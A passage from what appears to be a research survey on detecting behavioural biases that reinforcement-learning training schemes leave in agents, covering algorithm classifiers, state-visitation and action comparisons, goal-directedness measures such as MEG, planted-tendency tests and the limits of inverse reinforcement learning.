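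The evidence is strongest for DQN, the only purely value-based method of the five. The classifier recognised DQN just as often after the researchers added a second hidden layer to its network. The other methods' networks already had two, so the difference in depth does not seem to explain the result. PPO's signature was less robust, since an extra layer reduced the classifier's accuracy on PPO from 99% to 65%.

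If the DQN agents took their highest-rated actions during recording while the others drew theirs at random from their policies, a classifier could also separate the two groups by how irregular their actions look. Having the others take their most probable actions instead would show whether anything else distinguishes the groups.

Chen and colleagues looked for the actions that most influenced the classifier in Pong. For A2C these were mainly upward moves near the start of the sequence, for ACKTR early downward moves, and for DQN early pauses. Moves made while the ball is far away may have little effect on the score, so one would expect a bias in them to survive training.

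### Visible differences in strategy

A difference that a classifier detects can be hard to describe, but the one Milano and Nolfi (2022) report in *Qualitative differences between evolutionary strategies and reinforcement learning methods* is easy to see. They compared PPO with OpenAI's evolution strategy on Centipede and Breakout. The evolved players moved to one spot and stayed there for most of the game, while the PPO players kept moving around.

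Milano and Nolfi attribute this to how the two methods explore. PPO varies the agent's actions at every step, especially early in training. A strategy that depends on holding an exact position fails if random moves keep pushing the player away, so PPO can't find it. The evolution strategy varies the network's parameters instead and lets each network act almost deterministically, so holding a position can work. Sarsa detours around the cliff for a similar reason, since it learns, like PPO, a strategy that tolerates its own random moves.

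The explanation is plausible, but the players' scores were far apart:

| Game | PPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 4,182 | 26,047 |
| Breakout | 350 | 30 |

In Breakout, the evolved player may stay still because it never learned to follow the ball, which would be a lack of skill rather than a preference. In Centipede, the evolved player has a better strategy that PPO failed to find. Pong would allow a fairer comparison because the two methods scored almost the same there, averaging 19.99 points for PPO and 20.3 for the evolution strategy over ten runs each.

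Milano and Nolfi also added random variation to the actions of evolved agents in three simulated walking tasks. A small amount improved scores in two tasks and made no significant difference in the third, while variation as large as PPO's lowered scores in all three. This supports the idea that the evolution strategy relies on nearly deterministic actions, although the experiment compared the agents' scores and not their strategies.

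In *Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?*, Wolf, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues (2023) found differences among agents trained with DQN, D3QN (an improved version of DQN), A2C and PPO on a simple model of the economy and the climate. Each year, the agent can do nothing, make renewable energy cheaper, halve the rate of economic growth, or do both. The goal is to reach a state in which the economy and knowledge of renewable energy keep growing without a build-up of carbon.

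The algorithms learned clearly different policies, but from many starting points, all the agents that reached the goal began with similar actions. Wolf and colleagues suggest that the model has a bottleneck that forces agents to intervene early. If so, the agents acted alike where the task left them little choice and varied more once it allowed several good options.

The returns again differed. PPO earned the most when agents were rewarded for staying far from environmental and economic limits, but did worse with the two other reward functions, and A2C often struggled to learn at all. The researchers suggest that PPO's random choice of actions and its entropy bonus made it hard to keep to one action for long stretches, which DQN could do easily. This difference would be a bias if it persisted at equal return, but with three seeds per algorithm, a permutation test could not give a p-value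 below 10% for any pair of algorithms.

### How much runs of one scheme differ

Any difference between two schemes has to be compared with the differences within each of them, which can be large. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define a measure of variation between runs:

V = E( D( πᵢ(· | s), πⱼ(· | s) ) )

Here πᵢ and πⱼ are policies from two independent runs of the same algorithm, s is a state that the algorithm's policies visit, and D measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ in that state. For D, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over both directions. A V of zero means every run produces the same behaviour. They note that V should always be reported with a measure of return, because an algorithm that outputs the same useless policy every time also has a V of zero.

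One study trained two versions of soft actor-critic (SAC) on 18 simulated control tasks, with ten random seeds each. SAC learns a policy and two value estimates, and includes an entropy bonus. Returns were high, but the policies from different runs differed greatly. In a task where a simulated cheetah has to run, one policy began with a small hop, another began by walking, and a third made a medium-sized hop followed by a larger jump. The algorithm and the reward were the same, so an observer who saw only one of these agents could easily mistake its gait for a signature of SAC.

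As a remedy, Hussing and colleagues propose making an agent's choices more even wherever its value estimates are unreliable, by raising the weight of the entropy bonus, called the temperature, in those states. Suppose two actions have estimated values of 1.0 and 0.8 in one run, and 0.8 and 1.0 in another. At a temperature of 0.02, each run's agent almost always takes its higher-valued action, and the divergence between the two policies is about 10. At 0.2, each agent takes its higher-valued action only 73% of the time, and the divergence is 0.46. Hussing and colleagues prove that the divergence is at most 2κ if the temperature is at least 1/κ times the largest difference between the two runs' value estimates.

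In practice, one run has no access to another's estimates, so QED uses the disagreement between the two value estimates that SAC already keeps. Early in training, this disagreement predicted the disagreement between runs well, with an R² of 0.77 across the tasks.

With a suitable setting, QED reduced the divergence between runs by about two orders of magnitude without lowering returns. The strictest settings lowered returns by about 5% for one version of SAC and by more than 10% for the other. The cheetahs trained with QED all began with the same wide jump.

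A lower divergence doesn't by itself mean that agents behave more alike, because divergence can also fall when their actions become more variable. If two policies choose a joint movement from normal distributions whose means are 1 apart, their divergence is 50 when both standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.5 when both are 1. To check for this, Hussing and colleagues measured the distance between the agents' actions over 100 steps, and found that it fell too.

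Their results show that how much runs vary depends on the scheme, so this variation could be part of a signature. They also suggest a broader version of the permutation test. Five agents from each of two schemes form 20 pairs within a scheme and 25 pairs across schemes. If policies are further apart on average in the cross-scheme pairs than in the within-scheme pairs, the researcher can check how many of the 252 ways to split the ten agents into two groups of five produce a gap at least as large. All the pairs have to be compared on the same states, whereas Hussing and colleagues measure V on each algorithm's own states.

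A scheme may leave a signature even when its runs vary widely. Agents may differ in most respects and still share one habit, which could be why the Cart-Pole classifier succeeded with 50 agents per algorithm. Because of that variation, though, a few videos or sample trajectories are weak evidence.

A single policy can behave differently from one episode to the next. Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, ran trained policies 256 times each on two simulated robots, with noise in the actions, the observations or other parts of the task. They measured the spread of a policy's returns by the median distance from its median return. On Ant, the four-legged robot, with noisy actions, that distance was 0.87 for an evolution strategy, 108 for TD3 and 119 for SAC.

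Flageat and colleagues conclude that policies from evolution strategies are consistently more reproducible. Their figures support this for Ant, but on the other robot, HalfCheetah, the evolution strategy had a smaller spread than both TD3 and SAC only when the observations were noisy. The returns were also unequal. In the Ant example, SAC averaged 6,752 and the evolution strategy 4,349. The closest returns were those of TD3 and the evolution strategy on HalfCheetah with noisy observations, which were within 3% of each other. TD3's spread there was 230 and the evolution strategy's was 193, a much smaller difference than on Ant.

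This variation within a policy is separate from the variation between runs. Averaging the behaviour measure over many episodes of each agent reduces the within-policy variation, but it doesn't make up for having too few agents.

### Skill, hyperparameters and architecture

Neither these comparisons between algorithms nor Dereventsov and colleagues' comparison of policy entropy used agents selected for equal return. The Cart-Pole experiment came close to comparing agents at equal return, but only because good agents reach the same maximum score.

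Hyperparameters, the settings a designer chooses before training, are harder to control. A learning rate that suits PPO may prevent DQN from learning, so using the same settings for every algorithm is unfair. Such and colleagues chose settings to suit each algorithm, and Wolf and colleagues tuned each one separately for the highest return, but any difference in behaviour could then come from the settings instead of the update rule. Chen and colleagues handled this better by changing the settings within each algorithm and checking whether the classifier still worked. But their changes were small, and they did not vary the rate of exploration, which can determine whether Sarsa learns the path along the cliff edge or the detour.

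Architecture is easier to hold constant, though not completely. Flageat and colleagues gave every policy two hidden layers of 64 units. The Atari agents shared the layers that process the image but had different final layers. Wolf and colleagues likewise kept everything the same except the final layer. PPO's accuracy dropped when Chen and colleagues added a layer, which suggests that such details can matter.

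### Recognising language models

Researchers can also identify language models from their actions. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, had 14 models answer questions on Wikipedia and shop on Amazon through a web browser. A classifier received only events such as clicks, scrolls and key presses, and their timing. Its F1 was above 0.7 for most models and reached 0.96 for one, while guessing would give about 0.07.

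Timing was the most informative feature. Adding random delays sharply reduced the classifier's accuracy. Training on delayed records restored most of it, and the classifier then relied more on the actions themselves. The classifier also depended on the software that connected the models to the browser. Its accuracy fell almost to chance with different software, but training on records from both programs restored much of it.

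The classifier in this experiment identified combinations of model and software, not training schemes. The 14 models differed in size, architecture and pretraining, and there was only one trained copy of each, so the classifier could not separate the effect of a scheme from everything else that made a model distinctive. To isolate the scheme, researchers would need to train several copies of one starting model under each of two schemes, match the copies by score, and test the classifier on copies it had not seen.

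## How to reveal an agent's tendencies from its behaviour

A classifier can distinguish agents trained under two schemes without showing how they differ. To describe a tendency, an investigator has to decide what to record and how much to interfere. Recording ordinary behaviour takes little work, but it reveals a tendency only if the agent's usual situations prompt it. Building situations that expose a tendency takes more work, and the investigator has to guess in advance what to look for.

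### Where an agent goes

A state-visitation profile describes an agent by the share of its time that it spends in each state. In a small environment, the investigator divides the space into cells, counts visits and compares agents A and B with

d = ½ Σ | p_A(s) − p_B(s) |

where p_A(s) is the share of A's time in cell s. The distance is 0 for identical profiles and 1 for profiles with no cell in common. On Jensen's cliff grid with the higher start, the route along the edge and the route along the top each pass through 13 squares and have three in common. Their distance is 10/13, or 0.77, although both return 39.

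Counting becomes impossible in larger environments. A simulated two-legged walker observes 24 numbers, and ten bins for each would give 10²⁴ cells. Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki (2020), in *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit*, ran out of memory when they tried this. Their own method, the policy supervector, adapts a technique for recognising speakers by voice:

1. Run every policy for a number of episodes and record the states it visits.
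2. Pool the states of all the policies and fit a mixture of K normal distributions to them. Each component k covers a region that the agents visit, with a mean μₖ, a variance σₖ² and a weight wₖ.
3. For each policy, move the mean of each component towards the average of that policy's own states in the region. The new mean is α × (policy's average) + (1 − α) × μₖ, with α = n / (n + r). Here n is the number of the policy's states in the region, and r is a constant that limits the influence of small samples.
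4. Join the new means into one long vector per policy. In one dimension, the distance between policies i and j is ½ Σ wₖ (μᵢₖ − μⱼₖ)² / σₖ².

For example, if r is 16 and a policy has 48 states in a region, α is 0.75. If those states average 5 and the pooled mean is 2, the new mean is 4.25.

On five simulated control tasks, supervectors gave more stable distances between policies than most alternatives when only a few episodes were available. Kanervisto and colleagues then mapped about 30,000 policies saved at all stages of training. Policies from two evolutionary methods covered wide areas. Each PPO run traced a narrow path in the harder tasks, while A2C's policies formed small clouds. The maps show how the methods search, but they mix weak and strong policies, so they are not evidence that the methods produce different habits at equal return.

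Supervectors can miss behavioural biases because the method adapts only the means and keeps the weights fixed. Suppose one agent takes the left of two corridors 90% of the time, and another takes the right one 90% of the time. Their states within each corridor have the same average, so their supervectors are almost identical. Kanervisto and colleagues mention that the method could adapt the weights too, and a study of equally good routes would need this. Profiles also ignore the order of states, so an agent that circles a block clockwise has the same profile as one that circles it anticlockwise.

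### What two agents do in the same states

The investigator can instead give two agents the same list of states and count how often their actions differ. *Understanding the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Stork, Zaefferer and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to neural networks trained by an evolutionary algorithm. In a maze with 22 positions, the best agent chose different actions in eight positions from another successful agent that took a different route. It differed from the tenth-ranked agent in only one position, but there the tenth-ranked agent walked into a wall.

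The result depends heavily on the list of states. Even the best maze agent would have walked into walls from positions it had never visited, so including those positions adds arbitrary differences. In a second task, balancing a pendulum on a cart, the best agent and the agent ranked 1,000th disagreed in 33% of the states from the best agent's run, but in only 4% of the states from a very poor agent's run. The poor agent's run probably ended too early to reach the situations where good and mediocre agents act differently.

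Kanervisto and colleagues distrust action comparisons altogether. A single different action at a doorway can put two agents in different halves of a building, yet it counts as one disagreement. In a very noisy environment, two agents may choose different actions everywhere and still wander about in the same way. Their survey of what investigators can compare gives every option a drawback:

| What to compare | Drawback |
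|---|---|
| Returns | Different behaviours can earn the same return |
| Network parameters | A change in parameters may not change behaviour |
| Actions in fixed states | Ignores where the actions lead |
| Last state of each episode | Suits only tasks where the last state is informative |
| Frequencies of moves between states | Needs a great deal of computation |
| Whole trajectories | Episodes of different lengths are hard to align |
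| Visited states | Needs new episodes from every policy in the same environment |

To study behavioural biases, it makes sense to record both the actions in which a difference begins and the states it leads to.

Both teams checked their measures partly by correlating behavioural distance with difference in reward. In the maze, Stork and colleagues found a correlation of 0.29 over all known states and up to 0.72 over states from the compared agents' own runs. Such correlations are useful evidence that a measure detects real differences between agents. But a measure that tracked reward perfectly would be useless for finding biases, because the distance between any two agents with equal reward would be zero.

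### Selecting revealing moments

A profile doesn't show what a tendency looks like, and full recordings take too long to watch. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, produce a short summary of an agent's most important moments. A state is important if the agent's choice there has a large effect on its return, such as when a car reaches its motorway exit, an example from Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*. The usual calculation takes the difference between the agent's highest and lowest action values:

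importance(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

The investigator runs the agent, ranks the states it visits by this number and shows the top few with the steps around them. In a user study, people judged agents' capabilities better from these summaries than from baseline ones, and better still from a version that avoids showing similar states.

People in that study were judging skill, but the same ranking by importance can hide a bias. On the cliff grid with the higher start, moving right from the first edge square leads to a further 42 points and stepping down loses 100, so the square's importance is 142. At the start, moving right and moving down are equally good, and the worst move is at most 2 points worse. A summary would therefore show the agent walking beside the cliff but probably leave out the choice that took it there. Calculating importance also requires a value for every action,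 which DQN has and PPO normally lacks.

Disagreement summaries, which Amitai and Amir introduced, compare two agents directly. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) uses the same procedure to collect disagreements:

1. Let agent A act, and at each step check what agent B would do.
2. When their actions differ, save the state and let each agent continue from it separately for k steps.
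3. Return control to A and carry on to the next disagreement.

The output is a set of paired clips that begin in the same state. In Amitai and Amir's experiments, these summaries helped people see how agents differed and identify the better agent when there was one.

The procedure finds disagreements only along A's route, so the investigator should repeat it with B in control. Policy churn will also make many disagreements brief. To find biases rather than differences in skill, the investigator could keep only disagreements that recur across several saved copies and after which both agents earn the same return.

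### Observers that learn to predict

An investigator can also train a second network to predict what agents will do. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018) trained such a network, called ToMnet, on recordings of many agents in gridworlds. One part of ToMnet compresses an agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers that describes the agent's character. Another part uses that description and the current situation to predict the agent's next action. After training, ToMnet can predict a new agent's actions from a few recordings, and agents with similar habits tend to have similar descriptions.

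An observer's predictions depend on the agents it trained on. Suppose every agent repeats five actions with fixed probabilities, and the observer has seen a new agent act N times. If the probabilities in the training population follow a Dirichlet distribution with parameter c, a standard model of such variation, the best prediction for an action that the agent has taken n times is

(n + c) / (N + 5c)

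If the agents in a population nearly always repeat themselves, c might be 0.01, and seeing an agent act once implies a 96% chance that it will repeat the action. If they choose almost evenly among actions, c might be 3, and the same observation implies a 25% chance. An observer trained only on PPO agents could therefore misjudge a DQN agent. The numbers that describe an agent's character are also unlabelled, so the investigator still has to work out what they mean.

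### Offering the agent a choice

These methods can reveal a tendency only if the agent has a chance to show it. A choice probe creates that chance by offering options that the reward does not rank. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) built such probes for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The model read a grid as text and moved one square at a time towards a goal.

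One grid had two equally short routes, with a key on one of them. There was no door, so the key was useless, yet the model collected it in 67.3% of attempts. In other grids without a door, it picked up the key only 17% of the time, but 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, its training history shaped its behaviour, but the experiment involved a single trained model and could not test where the tendency came from.

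We can attribute the 67.3% to the key only if we know how often the model takes the same route when the key is absent. Arghal and colleagues ran a matched grid without the key and found that the model's paths often differed between the two versions, but they do not report how often it took that route in the matched grid. If it did so 60% of the time, the key would account for only about seven percentage points.

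They also reflected, rotated and transposed grids, and swapped the start with the goal, changing one feature at a time and keeping the task equally hard. None of these changes significantly affected the model's performance. This test could miss a bias between equally good moves, because every optimal move counts as correct. A model that always went left when left and right were tied would score the same on a grid and its mirror image. Counting how often it chose each move would reveal the bias.

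An agent can also make wrong moves because it misperceives the grid. Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the agent's internal activity. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Some of these matches could be accidental, because the reconstructions were imprecise. Even so, a behavioural test works best where the agent can easily perceive its options.

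Economists infer people's preferences from their choices and call these revealed preferences. The LessWrong post *can we learn much by studying the behaviour of rl policies* proposes applying this idea to trained agents by testing whether their choices satisfy the axioms of decision theory. For example, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Brown and Young's Elo scores for maze agents rely on a stronger version of this assumption. The post warns that an agent can satisfy the axioms without internally maximising anything.

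A natural way to test an agent's attitude to risk is to offer it two routes with the same average return but different variance. The agent must learn what returns each route gives before the test. If it first encounters the routes during the test, it may choose by their colour or position, so a preference for the steadier route would not be evidence of risk aversion.

### Measuring goal-directedness

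Suppose an investigator suspects that an agent pursues a particular goal, such as staying away from a cliff. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, quantify how well such a hypothesis predicts the agent's actions. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares the hypothesis with random guessing:

MEG(π) = max_β E_π [ Σₜ ( log π_β(aₜ | sₜ) − log(1/m) ) ]

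Here π is the agent's policy, m is the number of available actions, and π_β is the most random policy that achieves a given level of success at the goal. For a single decision, π_β chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). Behaviour is random when β is zero and becomes more competent as β increases. Taking the maximum over β allows for agents that pursue a goal imperfectly.

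In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse can run towards some cheese, for a utility of 1, or away from it, for −1. It runs towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction has a β of log 2, which gives the two actions weights of 2 and 0.5 and hence probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The average log probability is

0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50

Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always runs towards the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, and so does one that always runs away, because β can be negative.

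The cliff grid shows how MEG can detect a bias, and how it can miss one. A shortest route from the higher start takes 12 moves, with four actions to choose from each time. For the goal of maximising the return, the best predictor spreads its probability evenly over the 55 shortest routes. Every agent that always takes a shortest route then has a MEG of

12 log 4 − log 55 = 12.6

whichever of the 55 it prefers. Now add a small penalty for edge squares to the hypothesised goal. Only ten routes avoid those squares, so an agent that always takes one of the ten has a MEG of 12 log 4 − log 10, or 14.3. The difference of 1.7 means that each episode is 5.5 times as probable under the edge-avoiding hypothesis.

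Investigators should choose their hypotheses before seeing the agent's behaviour, because some utility function will fit almost any habit. MacDermott and colleagues point out that if the class of possible goals is rich enough, every deterministic policy has the highest possible maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) with respect to its own actions.

On a windy cliff grid, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) fell towards zero as an agent's moves became more random. It also fell when the goal area grew from one square to four, even though the agents still acted optimally, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence of pursuing it. When a neural network searched for the utility function that best explained each agent, MEG stayed high even with the larger goal area, because the agents always headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal containing only those squares predicted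 their behaviour better.

A low MEG score can mean that an agent acts at random, that the task is easy, or that the agent pursues something the investigator did not measure. The maximum possible score grows with the number of decisions, so scores from different tasks are not directly comparable. Two nearly identical policies can have very different scores if one early choice takes them to different parts of the environment. Computing MEG requires running other policies in the same environment, so recordings of the agent are not enough.

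MEG does not separate an agent's lack of ability from its failure to use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, address this with a different measure:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

An agent's goal-directedness (GD) is (R − R₀)/(R* − R₀), where R is the agent's average return, R₀ is the return from random actions, and R* is the return the agent would get if it used its abilities fully. Researchers can estimate R* by testing the agent on each part of a task separately, then simulating how well it would do on the full task if it performed each part as well as it did in those tests. Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of five blocks. If random towers average 15 cm, the model's towers average 16.5 cm and the simulation predicts 17.25 cm, the model's GD is 1.5/2.25, or 0.67.

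In spring 2025, Everitt and colleagues gave models blocks whose heights were hidden and let them take noisy measurements. All the models took fewer measurements per block when building a tower than when they only had to estimate a height. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, so the measure seems to capture a lasting tendency.

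A goal-directedness (GD) score below 1 doesn't show what the model is doing instead. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, which would conflict with measuring carefully. The calculation also assumes that a model tries at least as hard on the separate parts as on the whole task.

### Testing a method on planted tendencies

An investigator who finds no bias needs to know whether the method would have found one. The best check is to apply it to agents with a known tendency. Maree and Omlin provide a way to make such agents. They add a term to the training objective:

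J = E(R) − λL

Here L is the average squared difference between how often the agent takes each action and how often the designer wants it to. In a test on a six-by-six grid, the desired shares were 0% left turns, 60% straight moves and 40% right turns, and λ was 2. The trained agent reached destinations on its left by making a series of right turns. A second agent, trained with the left and right shares swapped, avoided right turns.

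Maree and Omlin's agents would suit a test of methods for detecting preferences, although the two researchers wanted to control behaviour and did not test any such method. An investigator could train several agents at each of several λ values, including zero, and have a colleague hide which agents had which value. A good method should identify the direction of the preference, rank the agents by its strength and find no systematic preference when λ is zero. If the method later found nothing in another agent, that would be evidence against preferences at least as strong as the weakest one it had reliably detected in the test.

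The test also has to control for return, because an agent that refuses to turn left takes a longer route to anything on its left. Placing destinations directly behind the agent avoids this problem, since turning around takes equally long in either direction. Counting turns identifies the preference directly, while a state-visitation profile might show only that the agents pass through different squares.

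A method for revealing tendencies must be able to find those planted in an agent deliberately, but this doesn't guarantee that it will find those left by training. A planted rule such as "never turn left" applies in every state, whereas a tendency left by training may appear in only a few.

### A protocol for attitude to risk

The following protocol combines these methods to compare a DQN agent with a PPO agent. In every episode, the agent faces one of four forks, whose routes are equally long. It learns from experience how much reward each route gives.

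| Fork | Steady route | Other route | What the choice shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.5 | 0 or 1, equally likely | Attitude to risk |
| Priced | 0.5 | 0.2 or 1, equally likely | Whether the agent gives up reward to avoid risk |
| Identical | 0.5 | 0.5 | Arbitrary habits |
| Control | 0.5 | 0.2 | Whether the agent has learned the task |

1. Train 20 agents with each algorithm, using different random seeds and the same layers for processing the image. Vary the side and colour of the steady route between agents, so that a preference for a colour can't pass for caution.
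2. Discard agents that choose badly at the control fork. At the even fork, both routes have the same expected return, so the remaining agents are matched there by design. Don't select agents by their return at the priced fork, because this would remove the most cautious ones.
3. Switch off learning and random moves. Test several copies of each agent from late in training to average out churn. For PPO, record the probability of each route as well as the more probable one, so that its random sampling doesn't look like indifference.
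4. Count the agents of each type that usually take the steady route at the even fork. Arbitrary habits should point in different directions in different agents, as at the identical fork, while an attitude to risk should push most agents of one type the same way. If 17 of 20 DQN agents and 10 of 20 PPO agents choose the steady route, a permutation test gives a p-value of about 4%.
5. Repeat the test on planted groups. During their training, pay an extra 0.05 for the steady route to make cautious agents, or for the risky route to make bold ones. If the protocol can't tell these groups apart, its results for ordinary agents mean little.
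6. Retrain with one part of the scheme changed at a time, such as DQN's rate of random moves or PPO's entropy bonus.

Most DQN agents should prefer the steady route because of the hot stove effect. Learning from stored experience may weaken this preference by correcting some unlucky estimates. PPO agents without an entropy bonus may settle on either route, while a lasting bonus should keep their choices closer to even. If the DQN agents' preference fades as they make more random moves, it probably came from a lack of data about the risky route. If it stays the same, the cause may be something else, such as how the network represents the two routes.

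## Whether behaviour can separate an agent's bias from its goal

Suppose most of the DQN agents in that protocol choose the steady route. They may be trying to earn as many points as possible but handling risk badly, or they may have come to value something other than points. The difference matters because more training may correct a flaw in how an agent decides, but it may make an agent with an unintended goal better at pursuing that goal.

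### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers from an agent's behaviour which reward the agent appears to pursue. Engineers use it when they can demonstrate a task more easily than they can write a reward for it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that economists developed similar methods independently. Its largest example is a Google Maps model that learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

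All such methods need a model of how the agent gets from a reward to an action. The maximum-entropy model assumes that better actions are more probable but that the agent sometimes takes worse ones:

π(a | s) = exp( β Q(s, a) ) / Σ exp( β Q(s, a′) )

Q(s, a) = E( R(s, a, s′) + (γ/β) log Σ exp( β Q(s′, a″) ) )

The sums run over all actions in the state, and a higher β means more consistent choices. The logarithm is a soft version of the maximum in Q-learning's update and approaches that maximum as β grows. A policy-gradient agent with an entropy bonus of weight τ = 1/β has the same optimal policy. To infer a reward, the method searches for the R that makes the observed actions most probable.

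For example, suppose an agent faces a one-step choice between A and B and picks A 80% of the time. Then β(R_A − R_B) = log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. The reward gap is 1.39 if β is 1 and 0.69 if β is 2, so the data show which option the agent prefers but not the scale of its rewards.

Economists reach the same formula from a different assumption. In their models, a person always takes the best option, but which option is best depends partly on circumstances the observer can't see. The same 80% can therefore describe an agent that chooses noisily or one that always chooses the best option using information the observer lacks.

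### Two explanations for one choice

Suppose an agent consistently takes a sure 50 points over an even chance of 0 or 100. If it values points linearly, both options are worth 50 on average, so the choice shows an aversion to risk. But if it values the square root of its points, the sure option is worth √50, or about 7.07, and the gamble is worth (0 + 10)/2, or 5. A risk-neutral agent with that goal would make the same choice.

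Offering more gambles doesn't necessarily help separate an agent's bias from its goal. The square-root agent values a chance p of winning x points at p√x, so it considers the gamble as good as a sure p²x points. An agent that values points linearly but treats every chance p as though it were p² does too. Both agents would swap the even chance of 100 points for any sure amount above 25 points, and they agree on every other gamble with a single prize.

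Gambles with two prizes can separate these agents. The square-root agent considers an even chance of 25 or 100 as good as a sure 56.25. The other agent considers it as good as a sure 43.75, if it treats the gamble as a sure 25 plus an even chance of 75 more. But we could also describe the square-root agent as valuing points linearly and using a decision procedure that takes the square root of every prize before averaging. No gamble can separate those two descriptions, because they always lead to the same choice.

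The agent may also just have a low estimate of the gamble after a few unlucky payoffs, as with the hot stove effect. Its goal and its way of handling risk could then both be ordinary.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, generalise the problem. They call the decision procedure a planner, which is a function p that takes a reward R and returns a policy. Even perfect knowledge of the agent's policy π tells the observer only that

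p(R) = π

They prove that every reward is compatible with every policy. The proof is short, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and returns π. At least four kinds of explanation therefore fit any deterministic policy:

| Goal | Decision procedure |
|---|---|
| None, because every action is worth 0 | Follow π whatever the goal |
| 1 point for each action that π takes | Take the action with the highest immediate reward |
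| −1 point for each action that π takes | Take the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| The opposite of the true goal | The true procedure, applied to the opposite of whatever goal it receives |

According to the last row, an agent that competently collects points could be one that wants to lose them but always acts against that goal. Watching it in more environments doesn't rule this out, because the reversed goal and bias together would produce the same behaviour in all of them.

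Choosing the simplest explanation is not enough to identify the true goal and planner. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both. For any pair that fits the behaviour, that program needs only one more step, applying the planner to the goal, to produce π. It therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π. The first three explanations in the table add only a few lines to the shortest program for π, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The reversed pair adds little more than two minus signs to the true pair.

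Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would consider reasonable is more complex than these. Their arguments concern humans and are mostly qualitative. For example, cultures and individuals differ in what they judge rational, so an explanation that reflects those judgements has to contain extra information. The conjecture is less convincing for a trained agent, because the training code, reward and random seed may be one of the shortest descriptions of its policy. But the other pairs could be built from that description with little added length, so simplicity still would not identify the true one.

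People often agree about one another's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, such as what counts as roughly rational. An algorithm needs similar assumptions to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour.

### What stays ambiguous when the model is right

Suppose the observer knows exactly how the agent decides. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which rewards the observer still couldn't tell apart, even with unlimited data. Two kinds of change to the reward never affect a maximum-entropy agent's behaviour.

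One is potential shaping, which gives every state s a number Φ(s) and changes the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose an agent walks from square A to square B and then to a goal worth 10 points, with γ at 0.9. Its return from A is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If Φ is 5 at B and 0 elsewhere, the agent gets 4.5 points for reaching B and 5 for reaching the goal, so its return from A is still 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9. All other routes through B also keep their returns, so an observer can't tell whether the agent values reaching B or only passes through it.

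The other change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. The model assumes that the agent considers only average reward, so an action that gives a reward of 0 or 100 with equal chance is equivalent to one that always gives 50. A method based on this model can't represent aversion to risk. When applied to a cautious agent, it has to attribute the caution to a lower reward for the gamble.

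These ambiguities are harmless if the aim is to find an optimal policy in the same environment, since every reward that fits leads to the same policy, but they matter when the environment changes. For example, if the lucky outcome becomes certain, the action is worth 100 under one reward and 50 under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that if actions have different effects in the two environments in enough states, the inferred reward can be essentially unconstrained in the new environment.

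An agent that never makes mistakes reveals even less about its reward. Its choices show which actions are best but not by how much, and they put few limits on the rewards in states it never visits. Data from several environments can reduce the ambiguity.

### Errors from a wrong model of the agent

An observer with a wrong model of the agent can mistake a bias for a goal. The Sarsa agent on the textbook cliff still takes its detour when random moves are switched off, although the detour scores at least 2 points less than the edge route. An observer who assumes that the agent is optimal has to conclude that avoiding the edge is part of its goal. A penalty of 0.2 points for each of the ten edge squares would be just enough to make the two routes equally good. The real reward contains no such penalty, and the detour is a bias left by the training scheme.

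*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows how much error the usual models can tolerate. A model that assumes the agent is optimal tolerates none. Boltzmann rationality, a close relative of the maximum-entropy model, still identifies the right optimal policies if the agent takes its best actions most often and every other action sometimes. The Sarsa agent fails this condition because its usual choice beside the cliff is not the best one. Assuming the wrong β is harmless because it changes only the scale of the inferred reward.

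None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how the environment responds to actions. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the resulting errors on a scale from 0, where two rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in the opposite order. Skalse and Abate could not guarantee an error below 0.5, however small the mistake in the discount factor.

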